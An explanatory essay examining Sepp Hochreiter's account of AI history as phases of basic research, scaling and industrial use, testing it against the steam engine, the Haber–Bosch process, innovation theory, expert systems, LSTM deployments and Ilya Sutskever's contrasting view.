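# The three-phase account of AI history, from basic research through scaling to industrial use

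## The three-phase account and its terms

Sepp Hochreiter, a German computer scientist, directs the Institute for Machine Learning at Johannes Kepler University Linz in Austria. In the 1990s he and Jürgen Schmidhuber invented long short-term memory (LSTM), a type of neural network that Google, Apple and others later used for speech and translation. In talks since late 2024, Hochreiter has divided the history of artificial intelligence into three phases. During basic research, scientists try out many ideas. During scaling, developers take an idea that works and make it much bigger. During industrial use, engineers adapt the technology to particular jobs in factories, power grids and machines. He thinks AI has been through the first two phases and is now entering the third.

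The three-phase account is part history and part forecast, and the forecast has the larger practical consequences. If the race to build ever larger general models belongs to a phase that is ending, companies and countries that could not afford to join it have lost less than they might think.

### Models, computation and cost

An AI model of the kind Hochreiter discusses is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets their values. A computer runs the model on examples, measures how wrong the outputs are, adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. A model's size usually means its number of parameters. The forecasting model *TiRex*, from NXAI, a company Hochreiter founded, has 35 million, while the largest language models have hundreds of billions or more.

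A large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It learns by predicting the next token across a huge body of text, and it answers a question by producing one token after another. Running a trained model to get outputs is called inference. A model is trained once or a few times but runs inference every time somebody uses it.

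Engineers count the work in FLOP, or floating-point operations, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The total for training a model is its training compute. By a common rule of thumb, inference takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6, because the computer must also work out how to change each parameter, which is about twice as much work as running the model. So training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOP.

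Take two invented models. Model A has 10 billion parameters and trains on 200 billion tokens, which comes to 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. Model B has only 1 billion parameters but trains on 4 trillion tokens, which comes to 2.4 × 10²² FLOP. Model B is a tenth of the size and needs a tenth of the computation for each token it writes, yet it took twice as much computation to train. Now suppose that Model A answers a question in 100 tokens, while Model B writes out a long chain of intermediate steps and needs 2,000. Model A spends 2 × 10¹² FLOP on the answer and Model B spends 4 × 10¹². The small model is then the more expensive one both to train and to use. "Smaller", "cheaper to run" and "trained with less computation" are three different claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others. (Both models would fall below 10²³ FLOP, the figure that EU rules use to mark out general-purpose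 AI, as Hochreiter complained in an interview with Judex (2026), in *KI-Forscher Hochreiter*.)

Some models use only a fraction of their parameters, called the active parameters, to process any given token. The compute needed per token depends mainly on the number of active parameters rather than the total.

The design of the network matters too. Most large language models are transformers, which compare every token with the others in their context (the text they are working on). Engineers call this "attention". If the text doubles in length, the number of comparisons roughly quadruples. A recurrent network, such as LSTM, reads step by step and carries forward a memory of fixed size, so doubling the text only doubles the work. NXAI bases its case for the efficiency of xLSTM, an enlarged LSTM that Hochreiter's group published in 2024, on this difference. But a fixed-size memory cannot hold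 everything, whereas a transformer can look back at any earlier token in its context. Much therefore depends on what the recurrent network discards, and The Japan Times (2025) described Hochreiter's interest as teaching models to forget efficiently.

None of this concerns the number of parameters, since a recurrent network can have as many as a transformer and still need less computation to run on long inputs.

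### How the account changed from 2024 to 2026

Hochreiter gave the fullest version of the account in a talk in Austria on 28 November 2024. According to the abstract of *Three Phases of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), technological change typically runs through basic research, scale-up and industrial application. The phases differ in what Hochreiter calls "methodological diversity", meaning how many technical approaches are in use and how evenly people spread their work over them. This diversity is high in research, low in scaling and medium in industry. He cites the steam engine and the Haber–Bosch process for making ammonia as precedents.

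In this account, the transformer defined the scaling phase of AI, and large language models are that phase's most prominent product. Hochreiter wrote that they can be taken for "sophisticated database techniques" but "have not fundamentally advanced AI itself". He expected variety to increase again in the industrial phase and the field to overcome the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's name for the observation that general methods with more computation tend to beat methods that build in human knowledge.

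In *Three Phases of Artificial Intelligence*, an undated set of slides with the same title as the November talk, Hochreiter credits the phases to a 2024 article by Gu and Koren on smart factories. His contribution was to apply them to AI and judge which phase the field is in.

He gave a second version, *Toward Industrial Artificial Intelligence*, in December 2024 at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. The structure was the same, but he described language models more generously, as "highly sophisticated knowledge representation techniques" rather than databases. He still said that they had not fundamentally advanced AI. His claims for his own architecture, xLSTM, became slightly stronger. In November he had said that it compared favourably with transformers on many tasks, and in December he said that it outperformed them in many cases.

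A year later Hochreiter won the Wilhelm Exner Medal, an Austrian prize for research that has benefited industry, and on 19 November 2025 he gave the laureate's lecture in Vienna, *Industrial Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The abstract, which the Wilhelm Exner Medal Foundation published in *The Laureate's Lecture 2025* (2025), keeps the two precedents and the pattern of high, low and moderate variety. It omits the "bitter lesson" and the explicit forecast of rising variety, although a move from low to moderate still implies a rise. Its criticism of language models, that they "have not fundamentally redefined the core of AI itself", is weaker than the one of 2024, since a technology can advance a field a long way without redefining its core.

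The most recent version dates from 17 August 2026, when Hochreiter spoke online to the Pattern Recognition Lab of the university in Erlangen. Maier (2026), in *Recording available*, published the video with an abstract that includes the three phases and describes the second as the scaling of "ever larger models on ever larger datasets". The abstract leaves out the steam engine, the verdict on language models and the variety of methods. These omissions are weak evidence of a change in his view, because the abstract is a single paragraph for a recording of more than an hour and a half, and the lab had announced the same talk with a differently worded abstract in *Invited Talk* (2026). Hochreiter may well still believe that variety follows the pattern.

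The industrial examples also changed. In November 2024 the main one was simulation, the use of computers to calculate how fluids flow or how masses of particles move. According to the abstract, conventional numerical methods reach their limit at about a million particles or mesh points (the points in space at which a program calculates the flow). Hochreiter reported AI methods that handle hundreds of millions and run 1,000 to 10,000 times faster. By the Exner lecture, the main example was time series, which are sequences of measurements in order of time, such as the vibration of a machine or the load on a power grid. The uses he listed ranged from predicting equipment failures to dynamic pricing in shops and algorithmic trading. In August 2026 the examples were machines and robots. In this version, a robot needs prediction, a working memory of its present situation and an episodic memory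 of past experience, so that it can recognise a familiar context and adapt. This is a shift of emphasis, because the NeurIPS abstract had already listed robotics alongside engineering, the life and earth sciences, and simulation.

The abstracts describe the third phase as just beginning over a period of almost twenty-one months. In November 2024, Hochreiter was "beginning to develop methods for industrial AI". The field was "now transitioning" into the third phase that December, "now entering" it in November 2025, and still entering it in August 2026. These descriptions are not contradictory, because a phase in the history of a technology can last for decades, but the abstracts give neither a starting date nor a way to tell that the phase has begun.

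### Five claims

The account combines several claims, and some of them could be false while others are true.

1. Technologies pass through basic research, scaling and industrial use, in that order.
2. The variety of methods is high in basic research, low in scaling and medium in industrial use.
3. Large language models scaled AI up without advancing it fundamentally.
4. AI is now entering the industrial phase.
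5. The industrial phase favours efficient, specialised models.

Hochreiter hedges the first claim. In the 2024 abstracts he writes that technological change "typically" has these phases, and in 2025 that revolutions "often" do. A single technology that developed differently would therefore not refute him, though many would, and two technologies that fit are not enough to establish the rule.

Testing the second claim requires a measure of variety, and none of the abstracts includes one. The result depends on what counts as a different method. Counting network designs will show little variety, because the field is full of transformers, but counting ways of training them or connecting them to other software may show plenty.

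Nobody disputes claim 3's point that language models are the great example of scaling. Whether they advanced AI "fundamentally" is harder to settle, because it depends on whether one judges by new principles or new abilities. Hochreiter's change of wording between 2024 and 2025 suggests that he means principles. By that standard, a model could do many things no earlier system could and still not count as a fundamental advance.

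The fourth claim is the easiest to confirm by accident. Industrial firms were using AI before 2024 and use more of it today, so evidence of a new phase would have to show that something besides the amount of use has changed. An industrial phase would mean that scaling has stopped only if the phases do not overlap.

Claim 5 is the furthest from Hochreiter's own wording. "Efficient" is his word, but "specialised" is a fair paraphrase of what he writes in his abstracts about adapting AI to real-world applications. He was already making the efficiency argument in February 2024, when Hannover Messe's *XLSTM* (2024) quoted him as saying that xLSTM is faster than transformers and needs less memory. He made it most fully in *Sustainable, Low-Energy, and Fast AI Made in Europe* (2025), presented on 4 December 2025 at EurIPS, a machine-learning conference in Denmark. He argued there that attention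 requires so much computation and energy that it keeps large models out of factories, cars and edge devices (hardware that runs a model on the spot instead of in a distant data centre). He said that xLSTM and TiRex reduce computation, delay and energy use without losing accuracy.

The abstracts do not mention smaller models, although many readers will infer them. The language of size comes from the company NXAI, whose *Efficient Industrial AI at the Edge* advertises "compact, low-power" systems. The circuit-board maker AT&S (2025), a partner of the Exner event, retold the lecture for its own audience and described the third phase as a turn to practical applications, without mentioning size. The distinction affects how evidence would bear on each claim. If models in industry stayed as large as ever but became much cheaper to run, Hochreiter's own claim would hold and the "smaller models" reading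 would fail. The reverse would be true if they shrank but used up the savings by generating far more tokens per answer.

### Hochreiter's company

Hochreiter has a commercial interest in the third phase. He founded NXAI and is its chief scientist, and the company offers the kind of model favoured in claim 5. Its stated mission is to turn research into "market-ready, high-efficiency solutions" for industry. Its current forecasting model is free to use under an open-source licence, but according to its *TiRex-2* page, NXAI also offers a "Pro" version on enquiry, with faster inference on industrial hardware and fine-tuning (further training) on a customer's own data.

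The examples in the talks have also changed along with the company's work. The slides present NXAI under the heading "Industrial AI", with simulation and xLSTM as its two lines of business. The Exner lecture made time series central in the year TiRex appeared. In August 2026 Hochreiter said that robots need working and episodic memory. On 3 November, Industriemagazin's *NEURA Robotics und NXAI* reported that NXAI and the robot maker NEURA Robotics were jointly developing such memory for robots.

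This may be because people who believe a thing is coming tend to go and work on it or, less innocently, because the account has changed to fit the products. The dates alone don't show which explanation is right, and neither would make the claims false. Anyone can check the history of the steam engine or count the methods in use without taking Hochreiter's word. His own interest matters most when he claims in the talks that xLSTM surpasses transformers and that TiRex beats the forecasting models of Amazon, Google and Alibaba, because he is then judging his own group's work against its competitors'.

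## The steam engine and the Haber–Bosch process as precedents

Hochreiter supports his first claim, that technologies pass through the three phases in order, with the examples of the steam engine and the Haber–Bosch process. The slides of *Three Phases of Artificial Intelligence* date them as follows.

| Phase | Steam engine | Haber–Bosch process |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | Hero's engine (1st century), Papin's steam digester (1679), Savery's engine (1698) | Berthollet (1784) to Le Chatelier (1901) |
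| Scaling | Papin's engine (1707), Newcomen's engine (1712), Leupold's engine (1720) | Haber (1909) |
| Industrial use | Watt's engine ("1878"), Boulton and Watt's engine (1788), double-acting engines (19th century) | Bosch (1910) |

The date 1878 is a misprint, since Watt patented his engine in 1769. More importantly, several of these entries arguably belong in a different row.

### The steam engine

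By the late seventeenth century, flooding was a serious problem in British mines. To pump the water out, Thomas Savery filled a vessel with steam and poured cold water over the outside to condense it. This left a partial vacuum, and atmospheric pressure pushed water up from the mine into the vessel. *The early development of the steam engine* (Frenken and Nuvolari, 2003) reports that this method could raise water only about six metres and used a lot of fuel. In 1712 Thomas Newcomen put a piston in a cylinder and connected it by a rocking beam to a pump rod, which could reach as deep as the mine required. His engines soon spread through the mines, but they still wasted fuel because every stroke heated and then cooled the cylinder. James Watt condensed the steam in a separate vessel, so the cylinder could stay hot.

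Some basic research did come first. Torricelli and Pascal had investigated atmospheric pressure, and Savery's engine clearly drew on that work. But the theory of heat engines came much later. In 1824, 112 years after Newcomen's design, the French engineer Sadi Carnot published the first account of how much work an engine can get out of heat. Technics History's *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* (2023) describes the theory of heat and the practical improvement of engines as separate until the 1850s. Even after that, Frenken and Nuvolari report, the thermodynamics pioneer Gustave Adolphe Hirn remarked that a full theory had been of little help to engine builders, because the needs of each industry dictated so much of the design.

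Hochreiter could answer that he never meant theory by "basic research". In his slides on the steam engine, he calls the first phase "basic development" and lists machines rather than scientific discoveries. If basic research includes trying out early machines, it is no objection that Carnot's work came late. But this makes the claim much weaker, because early versions of anything come before later ones.

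Industrial use is also hard to place. Hochreiter puts Newcomen under scaling and Watt under industrial use, yet mines had been using Newcomen engines for half a century before Watt's patent. Watt's engine also did not simply replace Newcomen's. Frenken and Nuvolari analysed 1,369 engines of known type built in Britain between 1760 and 1800, and counted 844 versions of Newcomen's engine and 481 of Watt's. The records miss some small engines and count some relocated engines twice. In 1827 the engineer John Farey wrote that coal mines still used Newcomen engines everywhere for pumping.

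The same data allow a test of the second claim, the pattern of high, low and medium variety. Frenken and Nuvolari described each engine by seven features, such as whether it had a separate condenser and whether it produced an up-and-down or a turning motion. These features allow 192 combinations, of which ten occur in the data. To measure variety they used entropy:

H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of engines with a given design, ln is the natural logarithm, and the sum runs over all the designs. H is zero if every engine has the same design, and ln 2, or about 0.69, if the engines are split equally between two designs.

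Frenken and Nuvolari start in 1760 because, leaving aside Savery's pumps, they found only Newcomen's basic pumping engine before then, although one of their tables dates a variant to 1731. Variety was therefore close to zero. It rose quickly from 1774, as Watt's engine became popular, and levelled off in the late 1780s. Their counts for the whole forty years give an entropy of about 1.57, equivalent to nearly five equally common designs. Ten equally common designs would give 2.30.

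This fits the second half of Hochreiter's pattern well. Variety was low in the period he calls scaling and moderate in the one he calls industrial use. The reason for the rise also fits his pattern. Until the early 1770s, only mines and metalworks used steam engines. Then textile mills, breweries and waterworks, which had different needs, began to buy them. Cotton spinning required a very smooth turning motion, and the best engine available for this was Watt's double-acting engine, in which steam pushed the piston both ways. Patents also added to the variety. James Pickard had patented the use of a crank to turn a wheel, so Watt had to invent a different gear.

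The first half of the pattern is harder to check, because the data contain no research phase with many competing designs.

Steam also gives mixed support to the idea that industrial use favours machines that are both specialised and efficient (claim 5). Newcomen engines cost between 75 and 95 per cent as much as Watt engines of the same power and were cheaper to maintain. A coal mine could run one on poor coal it could not sell, so saving fuel was worth little there. In Cornwall, where coal was expensive, mines bought Watt's engine. Richard Trevithick's high-pressure engine of about 1800 burned roughly 25 per cent more coal than Watt's (Nuvolari, *The theory and practice of steam engineering in Britain and France, 1800-1850*), but it was compact and cheap to install. Industrial users wanted an engine that suited their circumstances, which was often the less efficient one.

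### The Haber–Bosch process

The Haber–Bosch process combines nitrogen from the air with hydrogen to make ammonia, the raw material of most artificial fertiliser. The reaction needs high pressure, high temperature and a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up.

Fritz Haber, a chemist in Karlsruhe, at first thought the process impractical. He changed his mind in 1908 after measuring the reaction at 30 atmospheres (Catalysis Society of Japan, 2023). He concluded that the process could work if engineers could reach still higher pressures, pass the gas over the catalyst repeatedly, remove the ammonia without releasing the pressure, and find a much better catalyst. In February 1908 he proposed joint research to the chemical company BASF. In 1909 he demonstrated the synthesis in a laboratory apparatus with the rare metal osmium as the catalyst.

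BASF then gave the job to Carl Bosch. Bosch (1932) described his task in his Nobel lecture, *The development of the chemical high pressure method*, as expanding the synthesis "to an industrial scale". His first two large steel tubes burst after 80 hours. Bosch, who had started his career as a metallurgist, found that hydrogen was entering the steel and removing its carbon, which left it cracked and brittle. He could not keep the hydrogen out, so he used two layers. A thin lining of soft steel held the gas in, and a strong outer jacket bore the pressure, with small holes that let escaping hydrogen out before it could damage the jacket. The first reaction vessel of this kind dates from March 1911. BASF opened the first ammonia plant, at Oppau, on 9 September 1913, and in its first year it could produce 40 tons a day, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 180 million tons of ammonia thanks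 to the Haber-Bosch process*.

Historians usually treat Haber's work as research and Bosch's as scale-up, with industrial use beginning at Oppau. Hochreiter's slides instead place Haber in the scale-up phase and Bosch in industrial use. The usual arrangement makes ammonia a better example of his first claim, because a scientific result, an engineering programme and a working industry followed one another within a few years.

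The phases still overlapped. BASF was doing new research during the scale-up, and in 1912 it set up what it describes as the chemical industry's first materials testing facility. Scaling also continued long after industrial use had begun. Bosch reported that the capacity of large converters was still rising between 1917 and 1931. Beyond a certain size, the reaction in a converter gave off enough heat to keep itself going, so the engineers no longer had to heat the gas continuously.

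The search for a catalyst directly tests whether scaling reduces variety. Osmium was useless for a large industry because the world's supply was a few kilograms and the metal evaporated as an oxide on contact with air. Alwin Mittasch, a chemist at BASF, led the search for a replacement. He assumed the catalyst briefly forms a nitride, a compound of the metal with nitrogen, and he knew that nitrides form best in the presence of certain stable oxides. According to the biography *Mittasch, Alwin*, this led him to a cheap mixture of iron with aluminium and potassium oxides. Bosch's laboratory ran 24 test units day and night for years and eventually completed 20,000 separate tests. Bosch did not say how many different substances these covered, but he called the search "very broadly based" and the mixtures a completely new type of catalyst.

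Besides searching for catalysts, Bosch's team examined every known way of making hydrogen, tested a range of metals for the converter, and tried probably every compressor design then in existence.

None of this necessarily counts against Hochreiter's account, because he places Bosch's work under industrial use, where he expects medium variety. But Bosch was plainly scaling up the process, and classifying his work as industrial use leaves little in ammonia's scaling phase except a laboratory demonstration.

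A better defence is that BASF pursued fewer routes to ammonia while it tried far more catalysts. Until 1909, Bosch and Mittasch had been trying to capture nitrogen through cyanides and nitrides, but they abandoned that work for Haber's method. Whether the example supports Hochreiter depends on whether he would count routes or catalysts.

The later history is hard to fit to Hochreiter's pattern at either level. By 1932, Bosch believed that the whole world was making synthetic ammonia with mixed catalysts, chiefly based on iron. The variety of catalysts was therefore high during scale-up and low in industrial use, the reverse of the last two steps in Hochreiter's pattern. The variety of products grew, as Bosch's firm used its high-pressure technique to make methanol, urea and motor fuel from coal.

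### The manufacturing chart

Gu and Koren (2024), in *Smart Factories for Mass Individualization*, the article to which Hochreiter credits his phases, plot the variety of products against the volume made of each variant. Their chart has four stages:

1. In craft production, skilled workers make products that are usually one of a kind. Variety is high and the volume of each variant is tiny.
2. In mass production, which Gu and Koren date from Henry Ford's moving assembly line of 1913, factories turn out huge numbers of identical products.
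3. In mass customisation, which computer-controlled machines made possible from the 1970s and 1980s, one factory makes several variants of a product.
4. In mass individualisation, which Gu and Koren think is now emerging, a factory makes a different product for each buyer at an affordable price.

The first three stages have high, low and medium variety, as do Hochreiter's three phases. The fourth stage has no corresponding phase. Gu and Koren write that manufacturing is "coming towards a full circle", from unique products for the wealthy to unique products for ordinary buyers. Anyone who applied their whole chart to AI would expect variety to return almost to its original level.

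The deeper problem is that the chart concerns products, while Hochreiter's claim concerns methods. Products can become more varied while methods become more uniform. A 3D printer, for example, can make a thousand different objects by a single method. Gu and Koren themselves recommend standard platforms to which buyers add parts of their choice, such as a car interior or a hospital bed, and they compare these to smartphones, where a few operating systems support many apps. Such an industry has varied products built on rather uniform technology.

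Their stages are also ways of organising factories across all manufacturing, not steps in the development of one technology, and none of them is basic research. The chart may have suggested the pattern of variety to Hochreiter, but it is not evidence that technologies follow that pattern.

### Theories of innovation

Hochreiter's sequence closely resembles the linear model of innovation. According to Godin's *The Linear model of innovation* (2006), the model holds that innovation begins with basic research, continues through applied research and development, and ends with production and diffusion (the spread among users). The model's origin is obscure. Some writers trace it to *Science: The Endless Frontier*, the 1945 report in which Vannevar Bush argued for American government support of science, but people who used or attacked the model rarely cited a source. In a seminar abstract, Godin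 credits W. Rupert Maclaurin, an MIT economist who divided innovation into stages in the 1940s and 1950s. The linear model supports Hochreiter's order of phases in that it makes nearly the same claim, but it doesn't address the variety of methods.

The best-known attack on it comes from Kline and Rosenberg, in *An Overview of Innovation* (1986). They argued that innovation usually begins with a design, and that engineers turn to research only when existing knowledge fails them. People invented the bicycle and improved it for a century without an acceptable theory of why a ridden bicycle stays upright. In place of the linear model, Kline and Rosenberg proposed a "chain-linked model" with five paths:

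- The central chain runs from a possible market through invention or design, detailed design and testing, redesign and production to sales.
- Feedback loops run backwards along the chain, so that a failed test or a dissatisfied customer leads to a new design.
- Links to science run alongside the whole chain. Engineers with a problem first use what is already known and start new research only if that is not enough.
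- New science occasionally leads directly to a radical invention, as with lasers and semiconductors.
- Inventions, in turn, make new science possible, as the microscope and the telescope did.

Both of Hochreiter's precedents fit this model better than a linear sequence from research to industrial use. After his tubes burst, Bosch went back to study the structure of steel, and he changed the design based on what he found. Carnot developed his theory to explain steam engines that were already in use.

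Kline and Rosenberg support Hochreiter's emphasis on industrial use. They cite John Enos, who studied four new oil-refining processes and found that later improvements cut costs at a higher annual rate than the introduction of the processes had. In electricity generation, the coal needed for one kilowatt-hour fell from seven pounds in 1910 to less than nine-tenths of a pound in the 1960s, through a long series of small improvements that most people would struggle to name. If AI follows these examples, much of its economic value could come from work that looks minor to a researcher.

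The most relevant theory of variety is the one William Abernathy and James Utterback published in 1978. They divided the life of a product into three stages, which Utterback set out again in 1987 in *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries*. In the first, "fluid" stage, firms offer many different designs because nobody knows what customers will want. In the "transitional" stage, at least one design becomes stable enough to sell in quantity, and firms shift their effort towards better ways of making it. Eventually most producers adopt a standard form, called a dominant design, as happened with the diesel locomotive. In the last, "specific" stage, products are mostly standard, firms compete on price, and specialised equipment makes any change expensive. Clark (1985), in *Interaction of design hierarchies*, summed up the process as "technological diversity gives way to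 standardization".

Dominant-design theory and Hochreiter's account both describe variety that is high at first and then falls. They differ on the last step, where Hochreiter has variety rising again, while in the theory a mature industry normally stays standardised. Ammonia production fits the theory because it stayed standardised around the iron catalyst, but the steam engine fits Hochreiter's account because its designs diversified again.

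Utterback's account suggests why the two technologies differed. He wrote that radical innovation often happens when entirely new requirements are added to a stable set. Mills needed engines that could turn wheels, which mine pumps did not have to do, and builders responded with new designs. Ammonia, by contrast, is much the same product for every buyer. On this reading, variety returns when a technology gains users whose needs require different designs, and reaching the industrial phase does not guarantee such users.

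### The phases as a simplification

Some of the criticism of stage models is unfair. *In defence of the linear model* (2010) accepts that some criticisms are well founded but argues that many critics rely on loose interpretations and unwarranted assumptions. In *Linear model of innovation*, Hudson quotes a passage arguing that hardly anyone ever held the model as firmly as its opponents suppose.

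Hochreiter, who hedged his own claim, can use the same defence. A phase can be the period in which one kind of problem matters most, even if other kinds of work continue. Before 1909, the main question about synthetic ammonia was whether anyone could find workable conditions for the reaction. For the next four years, it was whether a steel vessel and a cheap catalyst would work at factory scale. After that, engineers worked on making the process cheaper and applying it to other products. Research and scaling never stopped, but the main problems came in the order the phase names suggest. The steam engine fits less neatly, because Watt's separate condenser was a new principle introduced after decades of industrial use.

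This version of the account is reasonable, but it is much less useful for forecasting because it does not explain what ends a phase. In Kline and Rosenberg's example of synthetic rubber, the delay before industrial use had more to do with the price of natural rubber than with the maturity of the technology. Chemists had finished most of the basic research before the First World War, but natural rubber was cheap between the wars, so there was little reason to manufacture a substitute. Synthetic rubber became important only when the Second World War cut off much of the natural supply.

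## Whether research, scaling and industrial use came in that order

AI's own history tests Hochreiter's order more directly than steam or ammonia does. Companies relied on AI for everyday commercial work in the 1980s, the 1990s and the mid-2010s, before developers began scaling up language models around 2020. Some of the largest systems of the mid-2010s ran on LSTM, a neural network that Hochreiter co-invented. If research, scaling and industrial use were separate periods, companies should have made little use of AI before the scaling began.

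### Expert systems in the 1980s

Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer maker, let customers choose from hundreds of parts, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. Staff had to check each order for missing or incompatible parts and work out where everything went in the cabinets. Digital had tried and failed several times to automate this with ordinary software. In December 1978 John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University took on the problem with an expert system, a program that applies if–then rules drawn from human specialists.

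According to McDermott's *The Formative Years*, the program, called R1, had about 250 rules when he demonstrated it in April 1979 and about 750 by the end of September. That autumn Digital gave it the 50 most recent orders, and six specialists checked the results and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Ten concerned finer details than human configurers normally worked out. Digital began to use R1 regularly in January 1980, after less than one person-year of development.

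Digital renamed the program XCON and kept extending it. By the mid-1980s it had 2,500 rules and configured every VAX-11 computer made in the United States, according to Polit's *R1 And Beyond*. By 1987 it had 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. Soloway's *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987) reported that it was getting harder to modify. Estimates of the annual saving range from $25 million to about $40 million. A University of Auckland text attributes the higher figure to Digital.

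IBM, Texas Instruments, General Electric and General Motors also built expert systems for internal use. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts investment in the technology at about $1 billion in 1985.

Research came before industrial use here, since universities had developed expert systems during the 1970s. But most of XCON's growth came after it entered regular use, when it acquired eight times as many rules, partly because Digital kept introducing new options. Unusual orders also needed many rules. McDermott had already found that special situations required twice as much knowledge as the basic task. Hochreiter puts scaling before adaptation, but at Digital the program grew because it was being adapted to its job.

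### Neural networks in banks in the 1990s

Banks spent a great deal of time and money reading the amounts on cheques. They considered a machine worthwhile if it could read half the cheques with less than 1 per cent error and leave the rest to people. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes one of the first systems to reach that standard on a realistic mixture of cheques.

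The program located the parts of a cheque that might contain the amount in figures and cut the writing there into possible characters. A convolutional network, which detects small visual patterns across an image, scored each possible character. The program chose the best-scoring string that made a valid amount, or passed the cheque to a person if its confidence was too low. In a test on 646 machine-printed business cheques, it read 82 per cent correctly and got 1 per cent wrong. The previous system had the same error rate but read 68 per cent correctly.

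NCR, which supplies equipment to banks, included the system in its cheque readers. How many cheques it handled is unclear, because the abstract gives several million a day and the introduction gives millions a month, but even the lower figure is mass use. In a 1997 conference paper, Le Cun, Bottou and Bengio, in *Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks*, had already reported that the system was in commercial use. (The "transformer" in their title has nothing to do with the later network design.)

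This success did not follow a race to build larger networks. LeCun and colleagues found that larger designs for a related network, which recognised writing on a pen computer, did not necessarily perform better and took considerably longer to train.

### LSTM at Google in 2015 and 2016

LSTM is the most awkward case for Hochreiter, because he helped to invent it and because it was in mass use before the transformer existed. In August 2015 Beaufays (2015), in *The neural networks behind Google Voice transcription*, reported that Google had rebuilt its voicemail transcription with LSTM and roughly halved the errors. By the end of September Google was also using LSTM for voice searches and commands in its app and for dictation on Android phones. (Beaufays dates the first LSTM in Android to May 2012. Google's September announcement, however, describes the advance of 2012 as a move to ordinary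 deep networks, so 2015 is the safer date.)

The network needed considerable adaptation before it was practical to use. According to *Google voice search* (Sak, Senior and colleagues, 2015), the team made the recogniser take in sound in larger chunks and calculate less often, which greatly reduced the computation. The model then began identifying sounds about 300 milliseconds late, because waiting for more of the speech improved its predictions. Users would not have accepted the delay, so the team trained the model to respond sooner. The finished recogniser was more accurate than the old one and needed much less computing power. Hochreiter assigns this kind of work to the third phase, but Google was doing it about five years before the race to scale language models began.

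Translation followed a year later, in September 2016, when Google moved all its machine translation from Chinese to English to an LSTM system. The system handled about 18 million translations a day, according to *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale* (Le and Schuster, 2016). When people compared translations of simple sentences side by side, it made 60 per cent fewer errors on average than the system it replaced. According to slides from the translation workshop IWSLT (2017), the project began in September 2015, and the team expected to need three years but launched in 13.5 months. By November 2016 the system covered eight languages.

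Google's translation project was scaling and industrial use at the same time. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) reported in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* that ordinary stacks of LSTM layers worked well up to four layers, barely at six and very poorly beyond eight. They got eight layers to work by adding shortcuts that carry each layer's input past it. Training one English–French model took about six days on 96 GPUs, the chips developers use to train most AI models. Google's collections of translated sentences were 100 to 1,000 times larger than the public ones.

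The same team also had to make the system fast enough for a free public service. They used less precise arithmetic and ran the model on a chip that Google had designed for neural networks. One test set took 384 seconds on this chip, compared with 1,322 on ordinary processors and 3,028 on a GPU.

The translation example has two small weaknesses. The system also used attention, the mechanism the transformer relies on, so its success was not due to LSTM alone. Google Translate is also a consumer service, whereas Hochreiter talks mostly about factories, power grids and machines. But he counts dynamic pricing in shops and algorithmic trading as industrial AI, so he can hardly exclude cheque reading or translation. XCON would count under even the narrowest definition, because Digital used it in the plants where it assembled and tested its computers.

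### Sutskever's ages of research and scaling

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who later founded Safe Superintelligence, divides the history of AI differently. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he described about 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and about 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling. He thinks the field is now returning to research, "just with big computers".

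Sutskever's ages differ in how people try to improve AI. In an age of research, they try one idea after another and see what works. The age of scaling began when the language model GPT-3 and the scaling laws convinced companies that they already had a recipe. The scaling laws are formulas that relate a model's performance to its parameters, data and training compute. The recipe was pretraining, the first stage of training, on a huge general collection of text. Companies liked it because more data and compute reliably produced a better model, whereas money spent on research might produce nothing. This explains why scaling took over, and it implies that scaling should last as long as it is the safer investment. Hochreiter's abstracts don't explain why scaling took over or what would end it.

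Sutskever has two reasons for thinking that pretraining is losing this advantage. One is that the supply of text is finite. Training compute depends on the model's size multiplied by the amount of text, so a developer who uses 100 times as much compute, and enlarges both equally, needs ten times as much text. That much text may not exist, even if the developer can afford the chips.

Sutskever also thinks that models are far worse than people at generalising, or applying what they have learned to new situations. He compares a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, but will probably have a worse career than a classmate who does very well after only 100 hours. He suspects that companies make the problem worse through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts at problems. Companies want high scores on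 well-known tests, so they may choose training problems that resemble those tests.

Hochreiter and Sutskever both think that scaling was giving way to another phase in the mid-2020s, but Hochreiter expects industrial use and Sutskever expects research. Their agreement about scaling doesn't settle which is right, because when a recipe yields less than it used to, it makes sense both to adapt the existing models to industry and to look for a better recipe. Each man expects the phase that suits his company. Hochreiter's NXAI offers industrial models, and Sutskever calls Safe Superintelligence an "age of research" company.

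Both forecasts could come true, since different people can do the two kinds of work at once. Sutskever expects AI to spread through the economy and companies to specialise in different niches. But he expects this specialisation to come from future systems that learn on the job as people do, and he thinks nobody yet knows how to build them. Hochreiter's industrial phase, by contrast, can begin with existing methods.

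Sutskever also forecast that 100 times more scale would make models different but would not transform everything. The events of 2026 have not settled this. Models improved quickly during the year, and the current approach showed no sign of petering out. But he expected improvement, and he didn't say when the approach would eventually peter out. A return to larger pretraining runs is evidence against the claim that the age of scaling ended in 2025, but it tests the forecast only if the runs are about 100 times larger than those of 2025 and use much the same methods. Even then, people would have to agree on what counts as a transformation.

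Sutskever's own evidence already made the date of 2025 doubtful. He said, based on posts on Twitter, that companies were using more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. That sounds like scaling with a different recipe, although he preferred not to call it scaling.

### Waves, summers and winters

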